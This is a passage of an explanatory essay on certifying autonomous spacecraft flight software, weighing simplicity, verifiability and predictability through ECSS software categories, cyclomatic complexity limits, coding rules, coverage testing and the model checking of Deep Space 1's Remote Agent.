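# Simplicity, verifiability and predictability in the certification of autonomous spacecraft software

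## Autonomous spacecraft software and the three properties

Flight software runs on board a spacecraft and controls it. It points the antenna, keeps the batteries charged and the instruments warm, fires the thrusters, stores data and carries out commands from operators on the ground. On an autonomous spacecraft it also selects some of the actions, often because Earth is too far away for anyone there to steer. Before the software flies, somebody has to decide, on stated evidence, that it is fit for its role. The standards for that decision were developed for programs that people specify line by line, and they do not fit software that makes its own plans or whose behaviour comes from training well. Engineers disagree about whether standards for such software should stress simplicity, verifiability or predictability. A program can have any one of these properties and lack another.

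### What flight software does

Engineers divide flight software into platform software, which runs the vehicle, and payload software, which runs the instruments. Platform software is conservative because novelty there puts the whole mission at risk, whereas a payload failure usually means losing only the payload. In the European Space Agency article *Software making space missions smarter*, Maria Hernek of the agency's flight software section compares platform software to a lorry that looks much the same from one generation to the next.

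Some of this restraint once came from hardware limits. Radiation in orbit disrupts ordinary chips, and the hardened processors that survive it lag several generations behind those on the ground. The first Spot Earth-observing satellites ran on 16 kilobytes of memory. Spacecraft in preparation in the early 2020s typically had 512 megabytes, roughly 32,000 times as much. That is still far less than a phone has, but it is enough to hold software that no single person understands.

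A good part of flight software exists for the moments when something breaks. This part is fault protection, or in European usage "fault detection, isolation and recovery". A monitor compares a reading, say a temperature or a wheel speed, with its allowed range. If the reading strays, further checks work out which unit is at fault, and the software switches to a spare or shuts the unit down. Speed matters as much as correctness. In its dependability standard, ECSS (2017) requires designers to compare the time needed to detect a fault and reconfigure with the time the fault takes to spread, under worst-case conditions. (ECSS is the European Cooperation for Space Standardization, through which ESA, national agencies and industry associations write Europe's common space standards.)

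When fault protection cannot repair a problem, it puts the spacecraft into safe mode. The ECSS (2023) glossary defines this as a configuration in which a spacecraft can remain safely, without help from the ground, for a specified period. Typically the software powers off everything non-essential, turns the spacecraft to a known angle to the Sun and waits for instructions. Keeping the spacecraft safe while it waits can require quick action. According to ESA, the software of the Solar Orbiter probe has only 50 seconds to turn its radiator out of direct sunlight before the instruments overheat beyond repair. A lander partway through its descent cannot stop and wait for instructions.

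### From timed commands to learned models

NASA defines autonomy as the ability of a system to reach goals while operating independently of external control. *A Method for Lunar Surface Autonomy Certification*, a 2025 paper, adds a condition from a partnership of NASA and US defence agencies: the system must have "some level of decision-making authority". This condition matters because much of what people call spacecraft autonomy involves very little decision-making authority.

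Timed command lists are at the low end of autonomy. Operators write a sequence of commands on the ground and transmit it, and the spacecraft executes each command at its set time. The lunar paper classes this as scripted autonomy, and it counts much of space autonomy so far as either scripted or partial in some other way. Conditional rules are slightly more autonomous. For example, a rule might stop an observation if the battery drops below a threshold.

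Operators send an onboard planner goals and constraints, and the software searches for a sequence of actions that meets them. Deep Space 1, a NASA probe launched in 1998, pioneered this kind of planning in deep space. The Perseverance rover's navigation software, which picks a path around obstacles, handled 88% of the rover's driving in its first year on Mars. People wrote the rules for finding those paths but did not choose the paths in advance.

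To build a learned model, people choose a structure, such as a neural network, and a training procedure adjusts its internal numbers until its outputs fit a body of data. No person writes the rules it follows. Φ-sat-1, a small ESA experiment, used a learned model to sort images in orbit so that only the most useful were sent to users. Joachim Fuchs, head of ESA's software division, notes that a failure there would not immediately lose the mission. That makes image sorting a relatively safe first use. A learned model that steers a lander would be much harder to approve.

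### Who approves it, and on what evidence

Most spacecraft have no outside regulator that inspects their flight software. The software is usually approved by the customer, the agency or company that owns the mission. Under ECSS's *Software product assurance* (2025), the supplier demonstrates to the customer that it has met the requirements and hands over the evidence. The arrangement repeats down the supply chain, so a company that builds a spacecraft for ESA is a supplier to ESA and a customer of the firm that writes its attitude-control code. Customer and supplier meet at a series of formal reviews, from the system requirements review at the start to the operational readiness review before use.

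Broadly, certification is the formal decision that software may serve in a given role. The ECSS glossary defines it as a formal assurance of compliance, which the supplier (first party), the customer (second party) or an independent third party can give. European projects more often use the term "qualification" for flight software. Stricter cases involve more authorities or requirements. In the United States, for instance, the Federal Aviation Administration licenses commercial launches to protect the public, and NASA has a separate certification for spacecraft that carry its astronauts.

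The evidence comes from verification and validation. Verification checks that the software meets its requirements, while validation checks that it does what the mission needs. Suppose the software is required to point an antenna to within half a degree, but the radio link needs a tenth of a degree. If tests show that it points to within half a degree, the software passes verification, but the mission still loses contact. In Fuchs's experience, when things go wrong, the cause is usually a parameter that somebody set wrongly at the outset rather than the software itself.

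ECSS's *Software* (2025) uses "verification" and "validation" more narrowly. Verification confirms that each development activity has adequate inputs and that its outputs agree with them, while validation confirms that the finished product implements its requirements correctly and completely. Some of what other engineers call verification therefore counts as validation in a European software plan. The broader meanings are more useful for autonomy, because software can implement a goal perfectly and the goal can still turn out to be wrong.

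### How much evidence: categories A to D

No project can examine all its software with equal care, so European projects rank software by the harm it could contribute to. Engineers begin with the function, for example "keep the solar panels facing the Sun", and identify the worst consequence if it fails, runs late or runs when it should not. They ignore any backups at this stage, but take them into account when they then assign the software a category.

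| Worst consequence if the function fails | Category with no backup | Category with an accepted backup | Category of the backup, if it is software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic, e.g. loss of life or of the system | A | B | A |
| Critical, e.g. loss of the mission | B | C | B |
| Major degradation of the mission | C | D | C |
| Minor or negligible | D | D | not needed |

ECSS calls such a backup a "compensating provision". It can be hardware, other software or an operator procedure, and it may block a dangerous command, monitor for trouble or take over the function. It can lower the category of the software it backs up by at most one step. For example, an onboard planner that could drain the battery and so lose the mission belongs in category B on its own. If a small monitor halts any plan once the charge falls to a set level, the planner drops to category C and the monitor takes category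 B. The strict scrutiny then applies to the monitor, which is a smaller piece of software.

ECSS sets conditions for relying on a backup. The supplier must show that the backup works in all conditions, except when the backup itself fails. The backup must also have enough time to intervene, which rules out waiting for the ground when a hazard leaves as little time as Solar Orbiter's 50 seconds. If the planner and the monitor share a processor or memory, engineers must reassess both categories, since one fault might disable the two together. No one may justify a lower category by arguing that the software will probably not fail. This restriction is a problem for learned models because their test results are usually error rates.

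NASA takes a similar whole-system view in its software engineering handbook. Failure tolerance there covers all of a system's capabilities, including its software, and a backup of a different design can provide it.

For software in categories A, B and C, ECSS requires that people who did not do the work carry out the reviews and audits. For category D, it drops that requirement, along with most of the special measures for critical software. If a planner is classified as D instead of C, nobody independent has to review it.

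### Simplicity, verifiability and predictability

The less a reviewer must understand to know what the software does, the simpler it is. Short programs are not always simple, because ten lines that depend on the exact timing of an interrupt may require more understanding than two hundred lines of plain arithmetic.

Verifiability is how far someone can show, by proof, analysis or test, that the software meets its stated requirements. ECSS's *Machine learning handbook* (2024), which offers non-binding guidance on learned models, defines it similarly and lists it beside "specifiability", the extent to which a list of requirements can describe a system correctly and completely. Verifiability depends on specifiability. A rover might follow the rule "photograph the brightest rock in view", which is simple and whose result anyone with the same view can predict. But if the requirement is to "choose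 the most scientifically valuable target", the rule cannot be verified against it until somebody writes down what counts as valuable.

Predictability is how well people can foresee, within stated bounds, what the system will do in a given situation. The handbook takes its definition from Europe's aviation safety agency: the degree to which a correct quantitative forecast of a system's state is possible, with a note that missing information or excessive complexity can limit it. Predictability therefore depends partly on who is forecasting, since a designer with a simulator and a full log may foresee an action that surprises the operator on shift.

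People often confuse predictability with determinism, which means only that the same input and internal state always give the same output. For example, a modest neural network might turn 20 sensor readings into three thruster commands through two layers of 64 units each, using 5,699 adjustable numbers. Once engineers freeze those numbers after training, the network repeats a fixed sequence of multiplying, adding and setting negative results to zero. The same 20 readings will always give the same three commands, provided the processor does the sums in the same order. Yet a reviewer could check every multiplication by hand and still not know what the network will do with readings nobody has tried. The handbook repeatedly describes machine learning as stochastic, which is fair for training but misleading for a frozen network in flight, which can be deterministic and still hard to predict because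 it is opaque.

Such a network may still be verifiable in a limited way. One method that ECSS describes takes a region of permitted inputs and calculates a region that encloses every output the network could produce from them. If that enclosure lies inside the safe zone, none of those inputs can produce an unsafe output, and the reviewer can know this without understanding the network. According to the handbook, the mathematics gets difficult for anything beyond trivial models.

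Concurrent tasks, meaning programs that take turns on a processor or run side by side, can each be simple yet hard to predict and verify together. Suppose two tasks each fire a thruster and then update a shared record of the propellant used. Each update has three steps: read the total, add the task's own amount, and write the new total back. The steps can interleave in 20 different orders, and only the two in which one task finishes before the other starts give the right answer. In the other 18, both tasks read the old total, so the record omits one of the firings and the spacecraft has less propellant than its software shows. If the tasks seldom run at the same moment, months of testing may cover only the two correct orders. With three tasks of ten steps each, the number of possible orders exceeds five trillion.

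Under the definition above, this pair was never simple, because a reviewer has to understand the scheduling as well as the tasks. But this makes simplicity a property of the whole arrangement, which nobody can establish by reading the parts one at a time. Large collections of plain if-then rules raise the same difficulty. ECSS observes that when enough rules interact, the result can look stochastic, even though people wrote every rule.

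A randomised planner also shows that software can be verifiable without being fully predictable. Suppose a rover's planner draws candidate routes at random, discards any that cross a forbidden zone or whose predicted energy use exceeds the budget, and returns the first route to pass. If a thousand draws all fail, the rover stays put. The proof that the planner keeps to its limits is short, because its output is either a route that passed both checks or the instruction to stay put, which is within the limits by assumption. This holds whatever numbers the random generator produces. Yet if 500 acceptable routes are equally likely, an operator who guesses one of them will be wrong 499 times in 500. Whether the planner counts as predictable depends on the bounds of the prediction, since an operator can foresee that the rover will stay out of the forbidden zone but not which way it will go round.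 The proof also covers only the *predicted* energy use. If soft sand doubles the energy actually needed, the planner can satisfy its specification and still drain the battery.

There are four positions on what standards should emphasise. Those who put simplicity first would allow only flight software that a reviewer can fully understand, even if this makes the spacecraft less capable. Those who put verifiability first would allow complex software if its makers can show that it meets its stated requirements. Those who put predictability first would require that the people responsible for the spacecraft can foresee, within stated bounds, what it will do. A fourth group would let the autonomous function be complex and rely on a runtime guard, a separate mechanism simple enough to check thoroughly, which monitors the function and blocks or replaces unsafe commands.

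## The case for putting simplicity first

Whoever approves flight software vouches for what it will do. People who put simplicity first argue that nobody can honestly vouch for a program they do not understand, however much evidence comes with it. Tests and proofs help, but a reviewer needs some understanding of the software to judge whether the tests resemble the flight and whether the requirements describe what the mission needs. A new feature should therefore be useful enough to justify all the extra situations someone has to think through, and the number of situations grows much faster than the number of features.

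### How the cases multiply

Suppose the software's behaviour depends on 20 conditions that are each on or off, such as whether a heater is running or an antenna has unfolded. If any combination can occur, there are 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, cases. Testing one case a minute, day and night, would take about two years. With 21 conditions it would take four years, and with 30 it would take more than 2,000.

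A minute per test can be optimistic. NASA's *Study on Flight Software Complexity* (2009) described several spacecraft on which testers had to simulate the launch and first manoeuvres before every test, which could take three hours. At that pace, the 1,048,576 cases would take 359 years.

Simulations on ordinary computers run much faster, and no project tries every combination. But the arithmetic also shows that simplification helps most when it separates conditions into independent groups. If the 20 conditions fall into two groups of ten, and neither group affects how the software handles the other, each group needs only 1,024 cases. The total drops to 2,048, or about 34 hours at one a minute, without removing any features from the software. The groups must actually be independent, unlike the two thruster tasks that shared a propellant record.

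### Growth and defects in NASA's software

NASA began its study in 2007 because flight software was causing problems before and after launch. Participants came from Goddard Space Flight Center, the Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), Johnson Space Center, Marshall Space Flight Center and the Applied Physics Laboratory. They counted lines of code from past missions, discussed designs at each centre, surveyed the literature and drew on a 2008 workshop of about 100 fault-protection specialists. They defined complexity as "how hard something is to understand or verify". This definition combines simplicity with verifiability, although software can have one without the other.

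Among robotic missions, Mariner 6 flew in 1969 with 30 lines of code, Viking in 1975 with 5,000 and Mars Reconnaissance Orbiter in 2005 with 545,000. The team fitted a trend of roughly tenfold growth every ten years. That rate depends heavily on Mariner's tiny program, and from Viking to Mars Reconnaissance Orbiter code size grew closer to tenfold every fifteen years. Software at Goddard, Marshall and the Applied Physics Laboratory showed no clear growth. Goddard's engineers had expected this because many of their science missions resemble one another.

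The team warned against treating lines of code, a measure of size, as a measure of complexity, but larger programs do tend to have more defects. According to NASA, an exceptionally good development process leaves about one defect per 10,000 lines after testing, and a very good one leaves about one per 1,000. At those rates, a program of a million lines would fly with 100 defects at best and more typically with 1,000. NASA expected the software for its crewed Orion capsule to be larger than that. If defects become ten times rarer with each step up in severity, around 900 of those 1,000 would be harmless, 90 moderately serious and 9 potentially fatal. These figures are rules of thumb rather than counts from a particular spacecraft. Many defects probably stay dormant because NASA usually flies spacecraft only in ways it has tested.

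Gerard Holzmann, who led JPL's Laboratory for Reliable Software and wrote two of the study's appendices, worried more about combinations of defects. He argued that almost all software failures in space missions result from several minor events that nobody expected to coincide. A hundred defects make 4,950 possible pairs, and a thousand make 499,500, about a hundred times as many.

Engineers can often protect against hardware failure by carrying a spare, but a second copy of a program contains the same mistakes as the first. Having separate teams write separate versions helps less than one might hope, because teams working from the same requirements tend to make the same design errors, as experiments in the 1980s showed. Writing several versions also splits the budget. If the project spends all its money on one small program instead, reviewers have more time to check each line.

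### Essential and incidental complexity

Most of the growth in flight software came from more ambitious missions. A spacecraft that lands itself needs software that an orbiter does not. NASA calls what the requirements demand "essential functionality". Engineers can move it from the spacecraft to the ground, or from software to hardware, but they can remove it only by dropping or relaxing a requirement. Incidental complexity comes from choices about how to build the system, such as the processor, the programming language or the way the program is divided up. (The computer scientist Fred Brooks had drawn a similar line in 1986 between "essential" and "accidental" complexity.)

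Two of the study's examples of incidental complexity involved painful work that made the spacecraft no more capable. One Goddard team had to write its own compiler, the program that turns source code into machine instructions, because the hardware chosen for the mission came with poor tools. Another had too little memory to work with and had to design a scheme for swapping code in and out.

Requirements can be unnecessary too. On one mission, a scientist asked for 99% of the data to arrive, so the software team designed duplicate units and fast fault detection. Late in the project, somebody asked why the figure had to be 99%, and the scientist quickly relaxed it. By then the team had built and tested the more complicated system. NASA recommended that projects write down why each requirement is necessary, after finding that these explanations were often missing or superficial. A standard that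 puts simplicity first could require such explanations for approval, and the mission would lose nothing it needs.

It is less clear whose understanding should count. Kevin Barltrop, who wrote the study's appendix on fault protection, distinguishes things that are hard to understand from things that are merely numerous. A brick wall has many bricks, each with its own position, but it is easy to understand. By contrast, few people understand the mathematics of attitude estimators, which work out which way a spacecraft is pointing, yet estimators cause less argument than fault protection does. A standard that required every reviewer to understand every part would have to reject estimators. It seems more reasonable to require that independent specialists understand each part and that somebody understands how the parts fit together. An estimator can meet that requirement because it rests on established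 theory, but a large neural network usually cannot, since even the people who trained it struggle to explain a particular answer.

### Measuring a routine

A standard needs something that people can measure, and the usual choice is cyclomatic complexity, which Thomas McCabe introduced in 1976. It counts the independent paths through a piece of code. Take a short routine that responds to an overheating battery:

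1. Read the battery temperature.
2. Is it above the limit? If not, go to step 8.
3. Add one to the count of high readings.
4. Has the count reached three? If not, go to step 8.
5. Switch off the battery heater.
6. Is the heater still drawing current? If not, go to step 8.
7. Put the spacecraft into safe mode.
8. Finish.

The value comes from a graph in which each step is a point and each possible move between steps is an arrow. It equals the number of arrows minus the number of points, plus two. Here there are eight points and ten arrows, seven from each step to the next and three for the jumps to step 8, so the value is 10 − 8 + 2 = 4. A quicker way is to count the three yes-or-no decisions and add one. Four tests cover the four paths: a normal temperature, an early high reading, a third high reading after which the heater switches off, and a third high reading after which it stays on.

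NASA's software engineering requirements, NPR 7150.2D, limit the cyclomatic complexity of every safety-critical component to 15. If a component exceeds the limit, the project manager or a technical approval authority must review the case and record the reasons for a waiver. Assurance staff are also supposed to obtain a risk assessment from the developers. The 2009 team found no project that made such measurements mandatory, and the requirement first appeared in version D, according to NASA's *SWE-220*, the handbook page on the rule. The same page cites studies in which the functions with the highest values tended to contain the most defects, though the results vary. Allowing a project manager to grant the waiver is a weakness, since that person is also responsible for the schedule.

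The battery routine has a bug that its score does not reveal. The count never goes back to zero after a normal reading, so three high readings spread over a year would switch off the heater. All four tests can still pass. Fixing the bug takes an extra step that resets the count, which adds one point and one arrow and leaves the score at 4. *Benefits of Applying Software Design Patterns to Backend Rust Applications* (2026) describes this limitation of the measure, which covers the order in which steps run but ignores how data moves between them and how deeply decisions are nested. *The cross cyclomatic complexity* (2020) compares two pieces of code that plainly differ in difficulty but both score 4.

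Developers can also meet the limit of 15 without making anything simpler. A routine with 29 decisions scores 30 and fails. If developers split it into three routines with 10, 10 and 9 decisions, these score 11, 11 and 10, and all pass. The split makes the reviewer's job easier if each routine makes sense by itself, but if the routines depend on one another's details, the reviewer still has to follow 29 decisions, now spread across three places. The limit is good at catching tangled routines, but a program can still be too complex for anyone to understand even when every routine in it passes.

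### The Power of Ten

Coding rules address the problem earlier, by restricting what programmers may write. Most sets contain well over a hundred rules, and programmers ignore many of them. In *The Power of 10* (2006), Holzmann proposed just ten rules for safety-critical C code, hoping that developers would follow so short a list.

| Rule, in brief | Why it makes the code easier to check |
|---|---|
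| Use only simple control flow | A reader or an analysis tool can follow the order in which steps run |
| No recursion (functions that call themselves), and a fixed upper limit on every loop | Engineers can show that each task ends and calculate its longest running time |
| No requests for new memory after start-up | Engineers know the total memory use before launch |
| No function longer than about 60 lines | A reviewer can examine a whole function at once |
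| On average, at least two assertions per function | An assertion states what must be true at that point, so tests and tools have something to check |
| Declare data in the smallest possible scope | When a value is wrong, only a little code could have changed it |
| Check the inputs to functions and the results they return | An error comes to light near its cause |
| Limit the preprocessor, which rewrites code before compilation | The code that reviewers read stays close to the code that runs |
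| Limit pointers, which refer to data by its location | Reviewers can tell which data an instruction will change |
| Turn on all compiler warnings and use analysis tools | Software finds routine mistakes before people spend time on them |

The rules make some code less convenient to write. They ban recursion, for instance, which is often the most natural way to search a branching set of options, so a planner may be longer. But without recursion, the chain of calls between functions can never loop back on itself, which makes automatic analysis much more powerful. Holzmann also wanted developers to rewrite code that triggers a false warning, because he thought safety-critical code should be clear enough for a tool to recognise as correct.

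Some evidence supports the rules on memory and returned results. In a 1995 experiment that Holzmann describes in the NASA study, testers fed random input to standard Unix programs. In one set of tests, they could crash 47% of the programs that requested memory while running, because those programs did not check whether the request had succeeded.

JPL's coding standard for C draws on the ten rules. Havelund and Holzmann describe how JPL checks code against its standards mechanically, as part of a certification process that also covers programmers' skills. They consider perfect software an unrealistic goal and aim to control known risks instead. Mechanical checking matters because flight software often broke the coding rules of the centres that wrote it, as the 2009 team found.

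### Complexity moved to the operators

The same NASA study contains some of the best evidence against keeping flight software small. When a team is behind schedule and considers dropping a function or leaving a defect in place, it usually asks first whether operators can work around the problem. If they can, the team often discusses it no further. Each workaround is small, but NASA found that they can add up to hundreds. Operators then have to remember every one and apply it at the right time, which leaves them less time to watch the spacecraft. Hiring more people late in a project does not help much, because learning how one spacecraft behaves takes about two years.

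On one mission, leaving out a file system for the onboard data recorder made the flight software simpler but didn't simplify the mission. Engineers had proposed a small file system, but managers decided it was too late to add one. After launch, scientists kept overwriting one another's data. Groups of 10 to 15 people met for about a year to solve the problem and ended up with fixed allocations, which discarded any data that exceeded them.

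The opposite choice can work very well. A two-spacecraft mission had to make risky manoeuvres soon after launch, and its programmers designed the software to make these easy to command. The operators needed between a tenth and a hundredth of the commands that other spacecraft had required, which left them free to deal with the few faults that occurred.

Those who put simplicity first can answer that they meant the simplicity of the whole mission, including its operators, and not just of the flight software. In that sense, a file system that saves a year of meetings is a simplification. This is a good answer, but it changes what a standard has to measure. A reviewer can use a tool to count decisions in code, but there is no agreed way to weigh 300 lines of extra software against 40 entries in an operator's manual. NASA could only recommend that projects consult operators early and try to estimate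 the growing burden.

Workarounds also need someone to carry them out. Holzmann observed that the engineers of Mercury, Gemini and Apollo constantly stressed simple design, and he took their success as evidence that complexity is less inevitable than modern designers assume. Those spacecraft carried astronauts, and a large staff on the ground could talk to them within seconds. A probe that has less than a minute to turn its radiator away from the Sun has no such help, so the mission cannot fly without that function on board.

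### Tasks with no simple program

Some tasks seem to have no simple program. For example, a rover may have to tell soft sand from firm ground in a photograph. The photograph is a grid of perhaps a million brightness values, and the values for the same patch of sand change with the height of the Sun, the dust on the lens and the angle of the slope. People recognise sand easily but cannot write down how they do it. A programmer who tries ends up with a long list of rules and exceptions, which may be as hard to understand as a learned model and less accurate.

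The usual code measurements are close to useless for a trained network. The small thruster-control network described earlier has 5,699 trained numbers, but the program that runs it needs only three loops (over the layers, the units in each layer and the inputs to each unit) and one test that sets negative results to zero. These four decisions give it a cyclomatic complexity of 5, comfortably below NASA's limit. The program can also obey all ten of Holzmann's rules. Replacing the trained numbers with random ones would make the spacecraft tumble without changing the complexity score.

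Each of the network's 128 hidden units either passes on a positive result or outputs zero, so in principle there are 2¹²⁸ on-off patterns, a number with 39 digits. Real inputs could produce only a small fraction of them, but even that is far too many to examine one by one.

A defender of simplicity can accept the network's low score, because cyclomatic complexity is only a rough substitute for how much a reviewer must understand, and by that standard the network is not simple. The defender would therefore keep the network out of important functions wherever an ordinary program will do. NASA's *Artificial Intelligence And Software Assurance* similarly advises managers to use machine learning only when people cannot write explicit rules for the task, or when the problem is statistical by nature.

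As a rule for approval, this would require the developer to show what explicit program the team tried and why it failed. The hard cases are those in which the explicit program works, but less well than the alternative. For example, a rover might use a plain rule that treats every smooth patch of ground as sand. The rule is safe and easy to understand, but the rover would take long detours around firm ground. Someone who puts simplicity first should accept the detours. But a lander must choose a site before its fuel runs out, and rejecting every doubtful patch may leave it nowhere to land, which could lose the mission.

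When engineers cannot avoid using a learned model, they can limit how much of the decision it makes. For example, a model might label the terrain, while an explicit rule forbids the rover from entering any area labelled as sand or left unlabelled. Reviewers could then understand the whole decision from the code, except for how the model assigns labels. They would need tests or mathematical analysis of the model to find out how often the labels are wrong.

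## The case for putting verifiability first

A reviewer can understand a program and still be wrong about it. The battery routine described earlier has only eight steps, yet a careful reader could easily miss that its count never goes back to zero. Those who put verifiability first therefore want evidence that other people can check, such as a test log, an analysis report or a proof. They would require this evidence even for small software, and they accept large and complicated software that has it.

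On this view, obtaining the evidence is part of the design work and is worth some loss of speed. For example, a designer could make the two thruster tasks that share a propellant record run one after the other in a fixed order. The software would be a little slower because one task would sometimes have to wait, but engineers would have one order to check instead of 20.

### Static analysis and test coverage

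Static analysis tools examine code without running it. A common kind tracks the range of values each variable could hold. Suppose a program stores 20 sensor readings, numbered 0 to 19, and a routine chooses which one to read. If that routine can return any number from 0 to 20, the tool warns that the program may read past the end of the list, even if no test has produced a 20. If the range is 0 to 19, a suitably rigorous tool can rule out the error for every possible input.

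Static analysis catches many ordinary mistakes. Denney and Fischer wrote in *Formal Safety Certification of Auto-Generated Aerospace Software* (2005) that most coding errors in aerospace were of this sort, such as reading outside the permitted memory or using a variable before it has a value. However, static analysis can raise false alarms, because a tool that tracks each variable's range separately may warn about combinations of values that never occur together. It also cannot detect that a program points the antenna at the wrong planet unless someone has specified the right one.

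Structural coverage measures how thoroughly a set of tests exercises the code. NPR 7150.2D, the NASA requirements that limit cyclomatic complexity to 15, also demand 100% "modified condition/decision coverage" for safety-critical components. To achieve it, testers must show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. Suppose a thruster should fire if it is armed and either the ground has sent a command or a timer has run out. Four tests are enough:

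| Test | Armed | Ground command | Timer run out | Thruster fires |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| 2 | No | Yes | No | No |
| 3 | Yes | No | No | No |
| 4 | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |

Tests 1 and 2 differ only in whether the thruster is armed, tests 1 and 3 only in the ground command, and tests 3 and 4 only in the timer. If a programmer typed "and" where the requirement has "or", test 1 would fail. A decision with *n* conditions needs at least *n* + 1 tests, so 20 conditions might need only 21 tests, while testing every combination would take 1,048,576.

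Full coverage is good evidence that the tests are thorough, but weaker evidence that the software is correct. The four tests of the battery routine reach 100% coverage but miss the bug, because no test can exercise a resetting step that the programmer left out. Coverage is almost useless for a neural network. The program that runs the small thruster-control network has only four decisions, and a single run on one set of 20 readings would almost certainly cover them all.

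### Model checking

Engineers also learn little about concurrent tasks from coverage, because testers usually do not control the order in which the steps of different tasks run. With model checking, engineers can examine every order. They write a simplified model of the program and specify the properties it should have, and a tool explores every state the model can reach. A state records how far each task has got and what values the variables hold. If the tool reaches a state that breaks a property, it prints the steps that led there, so engineers can replay the failure.

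This is feasible because many orders pass through the same states, and the tool needs to examine each state only once. Three tasks of ten steps each can interleave in more than five trillion orders. But each task can have completed from 0 to 10 steps, so there are only 11³ = 1,331 combinations of progress.

The number of states a verification tool must check multiplies with the possible values of each variable, and a single counter that rises without limit makes it infinite. Engineers therefore simplify the model, for example by letting the counter run from 0 to 2 and then start again. If they leave out something that matters, the tool can miss an error.

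Holzmann created SPIN, a widely used model checker. According to *Formal Verification of an Autonomy Architecture for Unmanned Aircraft* (2024), SPIN can detect deadlocks (tasks waiting for one another forever), loops that make no progress, and violations of rules written in temporal logic. Temporal logic is a notation for statements about time, such as "whenever a valve sticks, the software eventually switches to the spare". Engineers used SPIN on Deep Space 1 and later on the Mars Science Laboratory mission.

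### Remote Agent on Deep Space 1

The Remote Agent software planned and carried out Deep Space 1's activities for a few days in May 1999. Its planner turned goals into a schedule, its executive ran the many tasks in that schedule, and a third component diagnosed faults and suggested repairs. Two years before the flight, a group at NASA's Ames Research Center model-checked part of the executive, as Havelund, Lowry and colleagues describe in *Formal Analysis of the Remote Agent Before and After Flight*.

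Tasks in the executive depended on conditions such as the camera being on. A task locked that condition in a shared table to prevent another task from switching the camera off. A monitoring task, called the daemon, slept until something changed. It then compared the table with the spacecraft's actual state and interrupted any task whose locked condition no longer held.

In April and May 1997, the group reduced about 3,000 lines of the executive's code to a model of 500 lines. The modeling took about 12 person-weeks and the checking roughly another week. A typical SPIN run explored 3,000 to 200,000 states in 20 seconds or less. The group checked whether tasks always released their locks before they ended, and whether a broken condition always stopped the tasks that relied on it. They found five errors. One merely made some code run twice, but the other four arose when tasks interleaved in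 ways the programmers had not expected. The programmers thought that testing would probably have missed them.

One of the errors was in the daemon, which checked for new changes before going to sleep. If a change came after the check but before the daemon was asleep, the daemon missed it and went to sleep anyway. The group recommended making the check and the start of sleep a "critical section", a stretch of code that other tasks cannot interrupt.

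Meanwhile, the Remote Agent team was testing the software more conventionally. *Validating the DS1 Remote Agent Experiment* (Nayak, Bernard and colleagues, 1999) describes hundreds of scenarios run on fast, simple simulators and a few on hardware close to the real spacecraft. It reports that the team fixed over 800 bugs in six months. Havelund and colleagues give a figure of 100 to 200 in 18 months, so the two groups presumably counted differently. Because Remote Agent was an experiment, it did not have to meet the testing standards for flight software. Instead, the mission made sure a single command could switch it off.

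Remote Agent took control of Deep Space 1 on 17 May 1999. At around seven the next morning, controllers realised that it had not shut down the ion engine as planned. The spacecraft was healthy, but the executive had stopped. *Formal analysis of a space-craft controller using SPIN*, a journal article on the 1997 study, puts the spacecraft 96 million kilometres from Earth at the time. The team ended the run with about 70% of the experiment's objectives complete, and by late afternoon they had found the cause. Two tasks in the executive, here called A and B, had deadlocked:

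1. Task A checked for a new signal from task B, found none and prepared to wait for one.
2. Before A began to wait, B sent its signal.
3. A began to wait for a signal that had already gone.
4. B waited for a signal from A, which A would send only after hearing from B.

This was the same mistake as in the daemon, since both programs could be interrupted between checking for new events and starting to wait for them. It was in a different part of the executive, written after the 1997 study ended, so nobody had model-checked it. More than 300 hours of testing on JPL's flight system testbed had not revealed it.

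On the Friday after the failure, the Ames group tested whether it could find the bug knowing only that it involved communication between the planner and the executive. Half of the group read the code, picked out about 700 suspicious lines and passed them to the other half without explaining what they suspected. By Sunday morning, the second half had built a small model, and the model checker had reported the deadlock, confirming that the first half had been right to suspect that code. The test was not quite blind, because members of both halves had recognised the pattern from 1997.

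Remote Agent is probably the best evidence for model checking in spaceflight. Engineers used the method in a 1997 study to find a rare kind of error on the ground, and the same kind of error later stopped the software in flight. The study did not prevent the failure because it covered only the code they had modelled. A standard that relied on model checking would therefore have to require it for new concurrent code as well. It should also require developers who find an error of a known type to search the rest of the program for others like it, which might have been enough to prevent the Remote Agent failure.

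### What a clean test record can show

The journalist John McHale quotes Nicola Muscettola, one of Remote Agent's developers, as saying the team ran the program about 3,000 times on Earth and never saw the bug. That seems like strong evidence of reliability, and its strength can be calculated.

Suppose each run fails with probability *p*, independently of the others. The chance that *n* runs all succeed is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To claim with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below *p*, testers need enough runs that software with a failure rate of *p* would pass them all at most 5% of the time:

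(1 − *p*)ⁿ ≤ 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *p*). The logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and for small *p* the logarithm of 1 − *p* is about −*p*. So testers need about 3/*p* runs without a failure, which means 3,000 runs for a failure rate of one in a thousand and 3 million for one in a million.

On one of Deep Space 1's most realistic testbeds, the team could run only ten tests in four weeks. At that pace, 3,000 tests would take 23 years and 3 million would take 23,000 years. A simulator that completes a run every second could do 3 million in about five weeks, but the hard part is then showing that the simulated runs are enough like the flight.

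Remote Agent's 3,000 clean runs would support a failure rate below one in a thousand, yet the executive deadlocked within its first day in space. The flight probably differed from the tests in a way that made the deadlock more likely, since otherwise the failure would have been remarkably bad luck. Havelund and colleagues point out that the timing of tasks is very sensitive to the operating system and to whatever else is running. The formula applies only if the tests and the flight have the same conditions, and more runs on the same testbed can't show that they do.

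Fixing a bug creates a further problem, because the fixed program is no longer the one that passed the tests. As the flight approached, the board that reviewed changes to Remote Agent grew reluctant to approve even bug fixes and rejected six of the last ten requests. After the deadlock, the team quickly wrote a patch, but the mission refused to send it to the spacecraft without more testing. Remote Agent ran again that Friday with the bug unfixed and completed its remaining objectives.

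Careful selection makes tests more efficient, but the selected tests can still miss problems. The team chose tests for the planner so that every pair of parameter values appeared in at least one test. Nayak and colleagues describe a problem these tests could not reliably catch because it depended on three values at once: the time the engine took to start, the time until the next navigation pictures and the length of a turn.

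### Proofs about code

Theorem proving covers every input without running the program. Engineers add statements to the code about what must be true at certain points. A tool works backwards through the program and produces logical conditions that, if all true, guarantee the property the engineers want. A second tool, the theorem prover, then tries to prove each condition.

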